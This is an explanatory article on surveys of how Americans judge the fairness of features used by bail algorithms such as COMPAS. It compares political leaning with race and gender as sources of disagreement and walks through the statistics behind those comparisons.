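# Political leaning as a source of disagreement about algorithmic fairness, compared with race and gender

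## What these surveys ask and why disagreement matters

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research and public debate about computer programs that help courts, employers and public services make decisions about people. These programs, called *decision algorithms*, score or rank people so that someone can decide whom to release on bail, whom to invite to a job interview or which pupil should get a tutor. A *feature* is a piece of information about a person that the program uses, such as age or number of prior offences. People disagree about which features a program may fairly use and what a fair set of results would look like. Researchers have been running surveys, mostly in the United States, to find out who disagrees with whom. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, 23 of which took place in the United States, and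 found that the most common setting was criminal justice.

### COMPAS and the 2016 dispute

Much of the interest in criminal justice goes back to COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial program from Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive in jail, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Scores up to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

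The questionnaire asks about much more than the defendant's criminal record. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) reproduce items including "What were your usual grades in high school?", "Do you often feel left out of things?" and a question about how many of the defendant's friends have an arrest record. Race is not an input, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out.

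In 2016 a US news organisation published an investigation, ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, which concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the Broward County scores and checked which defendants had a new arrest within two years. A companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the counts, with medium and high scores lumped together as "higher risk":

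| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new arrest, how many had a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Of those with a new arrest, how many had a low-risk score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, how many had a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica's case rests on the error rates in the top two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have had a higher-risk score, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely to have had a lower-risk score. Northpointe responded with the kind of comparison in the bottom row, where a higher-risk score was right about equally often for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected ProPublica's conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.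 They preferred to test for *calibration*, which requires that a given score correspond to the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and COMPAS passed.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing mistake in these counts had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the percentages in the bottom row but has little effect on the error rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains.

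It is difficult to build a tool that passes everyone's test of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. In each group, the tool labels 80% of the future reoffenders high-risk, and two-thirds of its high-risk labels are correct. It therefore flags 60 people in group A, 40 correctly and 20 wrongly, and 24 in group B, 16 correctly and 8 wrongly. Group A has only 50 people who will not reoffend, so 40% of them are wrongly flagged. Group B has 80 such people, and 10% of them are wrongly flagged. This gap results from the different reoffending rates, not from careless treatment of group A.

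Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of high-risk labels that prove right, FNR (false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. If two groups have the same PPV but a different *p*, their FPR and FNR cannot both match. In the Broward County data *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. (These figures count new arrests, which is not quite the same thing as new crimes.)

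Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. Their three conditions were calibration, equal average scores for the reoffenders in both groups, and equal average scores for the non-reoffenders. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal reoffending rates. Replacing the algorithm with human officials would not avoid the conflict, because the theorem also applies to their estimates of risk.

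Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality to give up, and the mathematics does not determine which. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Procedure, outcome and opinion

The dispute over COMPAS was about *outcome fairness*, or whether the results of decisions are distributed fairly across people or groups. *Procedural fairness* is about how decisions are made. Social scientists use the term broadly, to include things like whether decisions are consistent and whether anyone can reverse them. Starke and colleagues observe that some computer scientists use it more narrowly, to mean whether it is fair to use a given feature. The surveys about bail use the term in this narrow sense.

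A program can use inputs that seem fair and still have unequal error rates, or the reverse. COMPAS does not use race as an input, yet its error rates were very different for Black and white defendants. And a person might object to counting the arrests of a defendant's friends even if the error rates were equal, because they think nobody should stay in jail for what other people did.

Objections of that second sort seem to be common when people think about features. The 2018 survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave respondents eight possible reasons for finding a feature fair or unfair, including privacy, reliability and whether the defendant had any choice in the matter. Respondents cited relevance to the decision in 74% of responses, far more often than anything to do with discrimination. The public's judgments about features may therefore depend on considerations that were hardly part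 of the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe.

All such surveys are descriptive. They measure what people think is fair, but whether people are right is a normative question that survey results can't settle. For example, even if 80% of respondents accept the use of juvenile records, it takes a further argument to show that a court may use them.

Opinion still matters for two reasons. First, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that a system can meet every formal criterion its designers chose and still seem unjust to the people subject to it, who then will not trust it. Their conceptual framework is at an early stage and has no data of its own yet. Second, the pattern of disagreement may reveal what the disagreement is about. In the 2018 survey, respondents differed mostly over matters that look factual, such as whether a feature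 causes reoffending. A simple statistical model used each person's assessment of a feature on the eight points to predict their fairness judgment, and was right more than 85% of the time. This may mean that people share much of their moral reasoning but disagree about the facts, in which case better evidence could bring them closer. That may be optimistic, since beliefs about what causes crime can also follow political lines.

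### How researchers put the question

In the simplest design, people rate one feature at a time. Respondents to the 2018 survey read that judges in Broward County had started using a computer program to help with bail decisions, and that it considered information such as the criminal history of a defendant's family and friends. They marked, on a 7-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", whether "it is fair to determine if a person can be released on bail" from that information. Most respondents judged half of the ten features unfair to use. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020) reused this wording in a bail survey that examined political leaning alongside race and gender.

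Other researchers describe a whole system and ask people to judge it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, told American participants about a program that scores job applicants from their résumés and cover letters and recommends whom to interview. Some participants read that, between similarly qualified candidates, the program tended to favour members of groups with a history of discrimination against them. Others read that it favoured the historically privileged, or that it treated all groups alike, or were told nothing further. Participants then rated how fair the algorithm was, from 0 ("Not fair at all") to 6 ("Very fair"). Because participants were assigned to descriptions at random, differences in average ratings reflect the descriptions rather than the kind of people who read them.

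Finally, researchers can ask people to compare ways of making a decision. Estornell, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, asked each of 114 participants which of two programs for hiring online workers to label pictures of dogs was fairer. One program used only a worker's performance at labelling. Another added eyesight, age and the occupation and income of the worker's parents, and had a higher stated accuracy. The researchers had made up the accuracy figures, and told participants so afterwards. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, had American parents compare a predictive program for handing out scarce tutoring with school counsellors' judgment, parents' requests, fixed rules and a lottery.

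A survey's design can change its results. In a pilot survey for the dog-labelling study, respondents rated parents' income and occupation among the least relevant features for such a job, and ratings of fairness closely followed ratings of relevance. But the participants who saw programs side by side, with their accuracies, overwhelmingly recommended the one that used parents' income and occupation, and their fairness judgments generally went the same way. This is not a clean test of the format, because these were different people with more information. But it is a reason not to treat a low rating for a feature as opposition to every program that uses it, and to be careful when two surveys with different formats seem to contradict each other about liberals and conservatives.

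### Reading the results

An invented survey can explain a few statistical terms that come up in nearly all of this work. Suppose 400 people rate, from 1 to 7, how fair it is for a court to use a defendant's age, and place themselves on a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers fit a regression, a statistical model that estimates how the rating varies with each of several characteristics, and get a *coefficient* of 0.3 for political leaning. This means that if two respondents of the same race, gender and age are one step apart on the political scale, the model predicts a rating 0.3 points higher from the more conservative one. The ends of the scale are four steps apart, so the predicted gap between them is 1.2 points.

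Suppose the *confidence interval* around that coefficient, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.1 to 0.5. Zero lies outside this range, so the survey gives fair evidence of some political difference, though perhaps a small one. For gender, the coefficient is 0.2, with men giving the higher ratings, and the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.5. This interval includes both zero and a gap of half a point, so the survey has not established whether men and women differ. The two coefficients are also in different units, since 0.3 is the change for a single political step and 0.2 is the entire gap between men and women.

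Now suppose the same people judge a hiring program. Half read about a program that treats all groups alike, and liberals and conservatives rate it the same. The other half read about a program that gives priority to historically disadvantaged groups, and liberals rate it two points higher than conservatives do. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of program type on the rating depends on the respondent's politics. An analyst who pooled the two halves would report a political gap of about one point, which is wrong for both programs.

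Differences like these matter because no neutral procedure can pick the right features or the right definition of equality. The question becomes, in the words of *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), "whose values will govern?" Grgić-Hlača and colleagues name several groups that could judge features, including policy makers, experts in the field, the designers of the algorithm, oversight boards and the general public. The more their judgments would differ, the more it matters who decides. If liberals and conservatives differ in their ratings by more than men and women do, or than Black and white respondents do, a board carefully balanced by race and gender could still lean heavily to one side.

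## The bail survey that put political leaning beside race and gender

The final version of *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, published in 2022, reports a survey in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 329 Americans how fair it would be for a bail program to use each of eight features. The ratings varied with respondents' political leaning, but mostly not with their race or gender. Some of the same researchers had noticed a political difference four years earlier.

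### The 2018 studies

*Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 200 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers judged nine features from ProPublica's Broward County data: the number of prior offences, the description and degree of the current charge, three counts of juvenile offences, age, sex and race. For each feature, they answered yes or no to whether using it is fair, whether using it is fair if it makes the predictions more accurate, and whether using it is fair if it makes one group, for example African Americans, more likely than another to be wrongly rated a higher risk of reoffending.

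Workers were most accepting of the current charge and the adult record, less accepting of juvenile offences, and least accepting of age, sex and race. They were more accepting when a feature improved accuracy and much less accepting when it led to unequal errors. The answers looked similar across gender and race, but workers who called themselves very conservative accepted the features more often than those who called themselves very liberal. Very liberal workers also changed their answers more when a feature led to unequal errors.

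This was thin evidence for a political divide. The researchers showed it in a chart of the two extreme groups and did not test it statistically. Still, the rest of their paper explains why such a divide would have practical consequences. They wanted to build programs out of features that people accept, so they defined the fairness of a set of features *F* as

fairness(*F*) = (number of raters who accept every feature in *F*) / (number of raters)

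Suppose ten people rate three features. All ten accept the current charge, six of them also accept juvenile offences, and two of those six accept age as well. A program that uses the charge and juvenile offences scores 0.6, the share of people who accept both, and adding age lowers the score to 0.2. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues searched for the most accurate program that reached a given minimum score. In the Broward County data, age was a good predictor, but many workers thought it unfair to use. The best program included age only when the researchers allowed about 55% of the workers to object to at least one of its features. If very conservative people accept more features, a panel with more of them would give most programs higher scores, and the best program could include a feature that a liberal panel had excluded.

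The other 2018 study, a survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues of 576 people about ten features from the COMPAS questionnaire, recorded political leaning but did not report results by it. Comparing its two samples gives a hint about whether leaning matters. One was 196 Mechanical Turk workers, of whom 57% were liberal and 17% conservative. The other was 380 members of a survey company's panel, chosen to resemble the US population, of whom 37% were liberal and 24% conservative. The two samples ranked the features in a similar order, but the odds that a panel member would judge a feature fair were 1.54 times those for a Mechanical Turk worker who had assessed it in the same way on the eight points, such as relevance and privacy. Both results are roughly what one would expect if conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals but ranked the features in the same order. The difference in odds could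 also have other causes, because the Mechanical Turk workers were much better educated and the two companies recruit people differently.

### How the 2022 survey worked

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran the new survey in December 2021 on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Respondents answered the bail question from the 2018 survey of 576 people, on the same 7-point scale, once for each of eight features in random order. The features were the number of prior offences, the description of the current charge, its degree (felony or misdemeanour), the number of juvenile felonies, the number of juvenile misdemeanours, age, gender and race. The list includes race because it comes from ProPublica's data, not from the COMPAS questionnaire.

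Respondents then reported whether they had heard of the COMPAS case, worked or studied in law or a crime-related field, had close friends or relatives who did, attended a bail hearing, or served on a jury. Finally, they gave their age, gender, race and education, and placed their political views on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative.

The researchers predicted that conservatives would give higher ratings than liberals and that women would give lower ratings than men. They also tested two opposite predictions about self-interest. Women, younger people and people who are not white tend to get higher risk scores from COMPAS. They might therefore object more than others to the use of gender, age or race respectively, or they might object less, since some psychological research suggests that disadvantaged people often defend the system that disadvantages them. The researchers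 examined everything else, including the overall effect of respondents' race, without a prediction.

Online platforms attract liberals, so the researchers ran extra rounds of recruitment aimed at conservatives, as well as at men and at people who had served on a jury, been the victim of a crime or been to prison. They dropped 9 of the 363 respondents for failing an attention check, 13 for leaving questions about themselves unanswered and 12 for giving their politics as "Other". Of the remaining 329, 51% were liberal, 24% moderate and 25% conservative. The sample was still younger and better educated than the country as a whole, with 60.5% holding at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 30% of Americans.

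The racial make-up of the sample is a bigger problem for comparing politics with race. Only 5.8% of respondents, about 19 people, were Black. The researchers compared white respondents with everyone else, grouping Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents together. A finding of no difference between these two groups can't show that Black and white Americans agree about bail algorithms, and the COMPAS dispute makes that the most interesting comparison.

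### The result across all eight features

With eight ratings from each of 329 people, the researchers had 2,632 ratings, but these don't amount to 2,632 independent opinions. Some people are generous raters and some are harsh. The model therefore gave each respondent a personal offset:

rating = constant + 0.236 × (political steps from very liberal) + (effects of the other characteristics) + personal offset + error

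Each step towards the conservative end was associated with a rating about a quarter of a point higher, with a standard error of 0.045, which implies a confidence interval from roughly 0.15 to 0.33. The four steps from one end of the political scale to the other correspond to a difference of about one point on the seven-point rating scale.

None of the other nine characteristics had a statistically significant coefficient. Men's ratings were 0.05 points higher than other people's, with an interval from about −0.15 to 0.25. White respondents' ratings were 0.09 points lower than everyone else's, with an interval from about −0.32 to 0.13. Both figures are gaps between whole groups, not changes per step. The researchers chose a sample size that would detect medium and large differences, because they thought small ones would hardly matter in practice, so the survey could easily have missed a small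 difference by race or gender.

The one-point figure is based on a straight-line rise in ratings, which the data only partly support. Average ratings rose clearly from very liberal to conservative respondents. Very conservative respondents were few, and their average is too uncertain to show whether the rise continues.

Controlling for political leaning could have hidden demographic differences, because race, gender and age are all correlated with political views in the United States. If white respondents gave different ratings from others because they were more conservative, for example, that difference would appear in the model as an effect of politics, not race. When the researchers removed political leaning from the model to check, age became barely significant, at 0.086 points per age bracket (p = .045), and having attended a bail hearing came close. Race and gender were still not significant,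 so the absence of a racial or gender difference in this sample does not seem to be a side effect of controlling for politics.

These results don't show that political views cause the ratings. Researchers can't assign political leanings at random, and something the survey did not record, such as trust in the police, might influence both people's political views and their ratings.

### Feature by feature

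Features vary a good deal around the average. The table lists the political coefficient for each feature and the ratings the model predicts at the two ends of the political scale. The predictions are for the model's reference person, who is aged 18 to 24, is neither white nor a man, has no bachelor's degree and has had none of the five experiences.

| Feature | Change per political step | Predicted rating, very liberal | Predicted rating, very conservative |
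|---|---|---|---|
| Description of current charge | 0.21 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Degree of current charge | 0.21 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Number of prior offences | 0.21 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.35 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 0.41 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Age | 0.22 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Gender | 0.10 (not significant) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Race | 0.19 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Juvenile records divide people most. For juvenile misdemeanours, the predicted rating crosses the midpoint of the scale, from 3.4 at one end of the political spectrum to 5.0 at the other. On the other features, the two ends agree on whether the feature should be used. Both accept the use of the current charge, for example, and both reject the use of race. If a court had to decide yes or no on each feature, the politics of the people answering would be most likely to change the result for juvenile records.

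Gender is the only feature on which liberals and conservatives do not differ significantly. The interval around its coefficient runs from about −0.02 to 0.23, which includes the coefficients for most of the other features, so this is weak evidence that the two groups agree about gender. The survey may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

Two other characteristics had significant effects on ratings of particular features. Men rated the use of race 0.267 points higher than other respondents. People who had attended a bail hearing gave much lower ratings to juvenile records, by 0.824 points for felonies and 0.700 for misdemeanours. These differences are about as large as the effect of moving two steps on the political scale.

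Leaving politics aside, the model has 72 coefficients, one for each pairing of nine characteristics with eight features. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would be significant by chance even if none of the characteristics had any effect. Three were, so the gender result could easily be an accident. The bail-hearing results are more persuasive, because they are large and concern two closely related features. But they rest on about 48 people, and the researchers deliberately did not ask whether someone had attended as a defendant, a victim or a lawyer. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that attending a hearing may be distressing and change people's views, or that people learn there that juvenile records are often confidential. A defence lawyer and a victim would presumably draw different lessons from a hearing, so it is hard to choose between these explanations without knowing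 people's roles.

Respondents' race had no significant effect on any feature in the final paper. In an earlier draft based on the same 329 people, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues reported that white respondents rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.412 points lower than others did. They suggested that white respondents knew about racial bias in juvenile arrests and adjusted their answers to what seemed socially acceptable. The final paper has the same coefficient, but its standard error rose from 0.204 to 0.220 when the researchers revised their model. A coefficient normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, and this one fell from just above that threshold to just below it. The final interval runs from about −0.84 to 0.02, so the results are consistent with a substantial racial difference over juvenile felonies or with none.

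The first version of the paper, from 2020, reported more differences between groups. It used an earlier survey of about 200 Mechanical Turk workers, in which fairness ratings were related to age and gender as well as politics. People also judged the use of age, gender and race differently depending on their own age, gender and race. The 2022 survey, with a larger sample from another platform, supported neither prediction about self-interest, and the overall effects of age and gender were no longer significant. The political difference appeared in both surveys, which counts in its favour, although the same research group ran both and asked about the same bail scenario. Two conflicting surveys of this size don't settle whether age and gender matter.

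### Same order, different level

The five political groups gave different average ratings, but they put the features in nearly the same order from most to least fair. The researchers measured this with *Kendall's tau*, a number that expresses how similar two rankings are. Take every possible pair of features and check whether both groups agree on which of the two is fairer. With *C* pairs on which they agree and *D* on which they disagree,

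τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

if there are no ties. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give something around 0. Eight features make 28 pairs. If liberals and conservatives disagreed only about whether gender or race was less fair to use, they would agree on 27 pairs and disagree on one, and tau would be 26/28, or 0.93. For every pairing of the five political groups in the survey, tau was equal or close to 1.

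In the table, the predicted ratings of the best and worst features are more than four points apart, while the largest political gap on any feature is about 1.6 points, so political leaning can shift all the ratings without changing their order much. Only features with nearly equal ratings, such as the two about the current charge, could easily change places.

Groups can also agree in their rankings even when many individuals within them rank the features quite differently, because the rankings come from each group's average ratings. In the 2018 survey of 576 people, nearly all the Mechanical Turk workers accepted the use of current charges and the defendant's own criminal history, but they were far from unanimous about the other eight features.

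Still, the difference between level and ranking matters when deciding what to ask people. If a county asked for the three fairest features, liberal and conservative panels would probably choose the same ones. But if it asked which features are fair enough to use, the conservative panel would probably approve more.

A difference in level is harder to interpret than a difference in ranking. Respondents rated individual features, but in a scenario that also involved a computer program, a court and the practice of keeping people in jail before trial. Someone who disliked the whole arrangement could express this by giving every feature a lower rating. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe left-leaning respondents as generally finding the use of an algorithm for bail less fair, whatever the features. They did not include a comparison in which a judge used the same information without a program, so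 some of the political gap may reflect views about algorithms or bail rather than features. The larger gap for juvenile records suggests that the features matter too, since a general dislike of the program should lower all the ratings by about the same amount, unless they are already near the bottom of the scale.

### Why conservatives might give higher ratings

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain the disagreement between liberals and conservatives mainly by how much control they think people have over their circumstances. Earlier research on poverty and crime found that American conservatives tend to explain people's circumstances by their own choices, while liberals more often point to social causes. In the 2018 survey of 576 people, respondents considered a feature fairer to use when they thought it was under a person's control. A conservative who regards a teenager's shoplifting as a choice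 would therefore think it fair to count, while a liberal who attributes it to a poor neighbourhood or a chaotic family would think it less fair. Luck egalitarianism, a similar view in philosophy, holds that people should answer for their choices but not for their bad luck.

This explanation fits juvenile records, where the political gap was widest, because people disagree about how responsible a fifteen-year-old is for their actions. It is harder to apply to race and age. Nobody thinks defendants choose their race, yet conservatives rated its use as less unfair than liberals did.

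In the 2018 survey, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that each extra point of perceived control, on a 7-point scale, multiplied the odds of judging a feature fair by 1.18, compared with 2.47 for perceived relevance. A modest disagreement between liberals and conservatives about relevance would therefore affect their fairness judgments as much as a large disagreement about control. Conservatives may think juvenile records are more useful for predicting what a defendant will do, which would be a disagreement about facts.

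The researchers also draw on moral foundations theory, according to which people base their moral judgments on several basic concerns but weigh them differently. In studies based on this theory, liberals express more concern about fairness than conservatives do, and women more than men. This could explain why liberals rated nearly everything lower. The same findings led the researchers to expect lower ratings from women too, but the 2022 survey did not show them, apart from the small difference over the use of race.

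A further suggestion may explain why the political gap was smaller for current charges and adult records. Research on welfare has found that political values matter less to people's judgments when they know whether a particular recipient deserves help. People may likewise see a defendant's adult record as direct evidence of what the defendant deserves, and so rely less on their general outlook. This is plausible, but the gap could also be smaller because these ratings were already near the top of the scale and had little room to differ.

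These explanations are all guesses based on other people's research. The survey had no questions about the causes of crime, how much control defendants have, or respondents' moral concerns. Researchers could test the main explanation without much difficulty by asking the same people about their politics, the fairness of each feature and how far it is under a person's control, and checking whether the political gap shrinks among people who agree about control. The 2018 survey of 576 people included all of these questions, but the researchers did not publish that comparison. The test would also be worth running outside the United States. The research linking political views to individual or social explanations of crime is largely American, as are the survey's respondents and its only scenario, so people elsewhere may not divide along the same lines.

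## How large the political difference is

In the bail survey of 329 people, fairness ratings had a statistically significant relation to political leaning but not to race or gender. In the model of all eight features, the coefficients, ignoring signs, are 0.236 for political leaning, 0.094 for being white and 0.049 for being a man. These coefficients are in different units and have different margins of error. When both are taken into account, the claim that politics matters more than race or gender holds for some comparisons but not for others.

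### One, two or four steps

The 0.236 is the predicted gap for only one of the four steps from very liberal to very conservative, whereas the other two numbers are gaps between whole groups. For a political gap of *k* steps, both the coefficient and its standard error have to be multiplied by *k*:

95% interval = *k* × (0.236 ± 1.96 × 0.0454)

| Comparison | Gap in rating (7-point scale) | 95% interval |
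|---|---|---|
| Very conservative minus very liberal (four steps) | 0.94 | 0.59 to 1.30 |
| Conservative minus liberal (two steps) | 0.47 | 0.29 to 0.65 |
| One political step | 0.24 | 0.15 to 0.33 |
| White minus everyone else | −0.09 | −0.32 to 0.13 |
| Men minus everyone else | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 |

The two-step gap is probably the fairest to compare with the race and gender gaps, because it is the difference between ordinary liberals and ordinary conservatives. The four-step gap is the difference between the two extremes, and very few respondents were at the conservative extreme.

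To find out whether one gap is really larger than another, we need an interval for the difference between them. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the standard error of that difference is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The two-step political gap exceeds the racial gap by 0.472 − 0.094 = 0.378 points, with a standard error of √(0.091² + 0.116²) = 0.147 and an interval from 0.09 to 0.67. It exceeds the gender gap by 0.42 points, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.69. Neither interval includes zero, so the survey supports the claim that liberals and conservatives differ more than white people and others do, and more than men and others do. The evidence is stronger for the four-step gap.

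The gap in views between people one step apart in political leaning, such as moderates and conservatives, is not clearly larger than the racial or gender gap. It exceeds the racial gap by 0.14 points (−0.10 to 0.39) and the gender gap by 0.19 points (−0.03 to 0.41), but both intervals include zero.

The claim is also weaker for some individual features. On the use of race, the two-step political gap was 0.38 points, which is not significantly larger than the 0.267 points by which men's ratings exceeded other people's. On juvenile felonies, the two-step political gap was 0.71 points and white respondents' ratings were 0.41 points below everyone else's, but the survey is again too small to tell the two gaps apart. Relative to their standard errors, these are the largest gender and racial gaps among the eight features, so chance has probably exaggerated them. Still, someone who cares mainly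 about juvenile records can't rely on the average over all features.

### Why a significant result may not be larger than a non-significant one

In the published table, the coefficient for political leaning has three stars for statistical significance, and those for race and gender have none. In *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, Gelman and Stern (2006) warn against ranking results by their significance. They recommend testing the difference between two results directly.

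Gelman (2005) gives an example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, both with a standard error of 10. The first result is significant and the second is far from significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, which could easily be chance. Even a large difference in p-values can mislead. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would call very strong evidence, is only about 1.5 standard errors away from a p-value of 0.2, which most would ignore.

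In the bail survey, the p-value is below 0.001 for one political step and about 0.63 for gender, but the p-value for the difference between the two effects is about 0.10. Political leaning is statistically significant partly because the survey estimated its effect more precisely. Its standard error is less than half that for gender, since one political step is a smaller unit than the whole distance between two groups.

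### Putting the characteristics on one scale

Instead of choosing a number of steps, we can ask how much the rating changes for one *standard deviation* of each characteristic, which is a measure of how much people in the sample vary. This requires an assumption, because the published percentages lump very liberal respondents together with liberal ones (50.8%) and very conservative respondents with conservative ones (24.9%). Suppose half of the liberals were very liberal and a fifth of the conservatives were very conservative. The standard deviation of political leaning is then about 1.2 steps, and the results are:

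| Characteristic | Standard deviation | Change in rating per standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | 1.2 steps | 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.39 |
| White | 0.44 | −0.04 | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| Man | 0.50 | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

The political difference is clearly the largest of the three on this measure. The assumption about extreme answers has little effect on this result: if nobody had chosen them, the standard deviation would be 0.83 steps and the political figure would be 0.20, still significantly larger than the figures for race and gender.

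However, this measure tends to be larger for characteristics on which the sample varies a lot, so a small group can disagree strongly with everyone else and still produce a small figure. Black respondents made up 5.8% of the sample, so a yes-or-no variable for being Black would have a standard deviation of only 0.23. Even if Black respondents had rated every feature a full point lower than everyone else, the difference per standard deviation would be 0.23 points, less than the figure for politics.

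It is also possible to estimate how much of the variation between people each characteristic accounts for, without any assumption about the political extremes. If *t* is a coefficient divided by its standard error, then the share of the variation left over by the other characteristics is approximately

share = *t*² / (*t*² + 318)

where 318 is the number of respondents minus the number of coefficients in the model. Political leaning has a *t* of 5.2 and a share of about 8%. Race accounts for about 0.2% and gender for less than 0.1%.

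Political leaning explains much more of the disagreement than race or gender does, but most of the disagreement is unrelated to any of the three. The published standard errors imply that average ratings still vary among people with the same measured characteristics, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points. If those averages follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen conservative will rate the features as fairer to use than a randomly chosen liberal will about 64% of the time, so knowing someone's politics helps to predict their ratings, but not by very much.

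### What holding politics constant can hide

All the racial and gender gaps so far are between people with the same political leaning, so they leave out any difference that arises because racial or gender groups differ in political leaning.

Suppose non-white respondents are on average half a step more liberal than white respondents, race makes no difference among people with the same politics, and each step in the conservative direction still adds 0.236 points. White respondents will then give ratings 0.5 × 0.236 = 0.118 points higher on average. The estimated racial gap will be zero in a model that includes political leaning and 0.12 in a model that leaves it out. Both estimates are correct. The zero means that knowing a person's race doesn't help predict their rating once we know their politics. A county would want the 0.12 figure if it were choosing a panel by race and had no information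 about the members' politics.

Overlap between race and politics can also hide a racial gap when their effects run in opposite directions. The survey estimated that white respondents rate features 0.094 points lower than others with the same politics. If white respondents were also half a step more conservative, that would raise their ratings by 0.118 points, leaving them about 0.02 points higher overall.

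When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues refitted their model without political leaning, the coefficient for men doubled from 0.049 to 0.099 (interval about −0.11 to 0.31), and the coefficient for white respondents went from −0.094 to −0.074 (interval −0.31 to 0.16). These changes imply that the men in the sample were about a fifth of a step more conservative than other respondents (0.050 / 0.236), and the white respondents less than a tenth of a step more conservative than the rest. Age overlapped more with politics. Its coefficient rose from 0.049 to 0.086, so over two-fifths of the relation between age and ratings ran through political leaning.

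White and non-white respondents would have to be two steps apart in political leaning, on average, for politics alone to produce a racial gap as large as the one between liberals and conservatives.

The sample had far less overlap than that, but two caveats apply. The model without politics still held education and the five legal experiences constant. If Black Americans are more likely to have attended a bail hearing, for instance, and this lowers their ratings, that part of the racial difference is missing from both models. The researchers also recruited extra conservatives through an online platform, so race, gender and politics may have overlapped less in their sample than in the country. Nationally, men are 12 percentage points more likely than women to side with the Republican Party, according to the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation.

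### Nineteen Black respondents

The sample had about 242 white respondents and 87 others, of whom roughly 34 were Asian, 25 Hispanic, 19 Black and 9 of another background. The racial coefficient compares the white respondents with all the others as a single group, and averages over the differences within that group.

Suppose the 19 Black respondents rated the features a full point lower than white respondents did, and the other 68 rated them 0.3 points higher. The average for the combined group would differ from the white average by

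(19 × −1 + 68 × 0.3) / 87 = 0.02 points

and the model would find no racial gap, even though Black and white respondents were as far apart as the two ends of the political scale. There is no evidence that this happened, but it isn't far-fetched to think that Black respondents might give lower ratings. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues themselves cite earlier research in which African Americans were more likely than others to see the criminal justice system as unfair.

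Separating the groups would not have helped much, because the survey had too little *statistical power*, which is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report a 97% chance of detecting a medium gap between white and non-white respondents, and a 99% chance of detecting one between men and others. A medium gap is half a standard deviation, or a little under half a point, about the size of the gap between liberals and conservatives. For a small gap of a fifth of a standard deviation, the same kind of calculation gives chances of only about 35% and 42%.

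With 19 Black and 242 white respondents, the chance of detecting a medium gap would have been about 54%, and the interval around the estimated gap would have extended about 0.43 points in each direction. Doubling the number of Black respondents would have raised the chance to 80%, the usual target. This would have cost little, because the researchers paid each respondent about a dollar and were already recruiting conservatives, men and former jurors separately.

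### Party, race and gender in general political values

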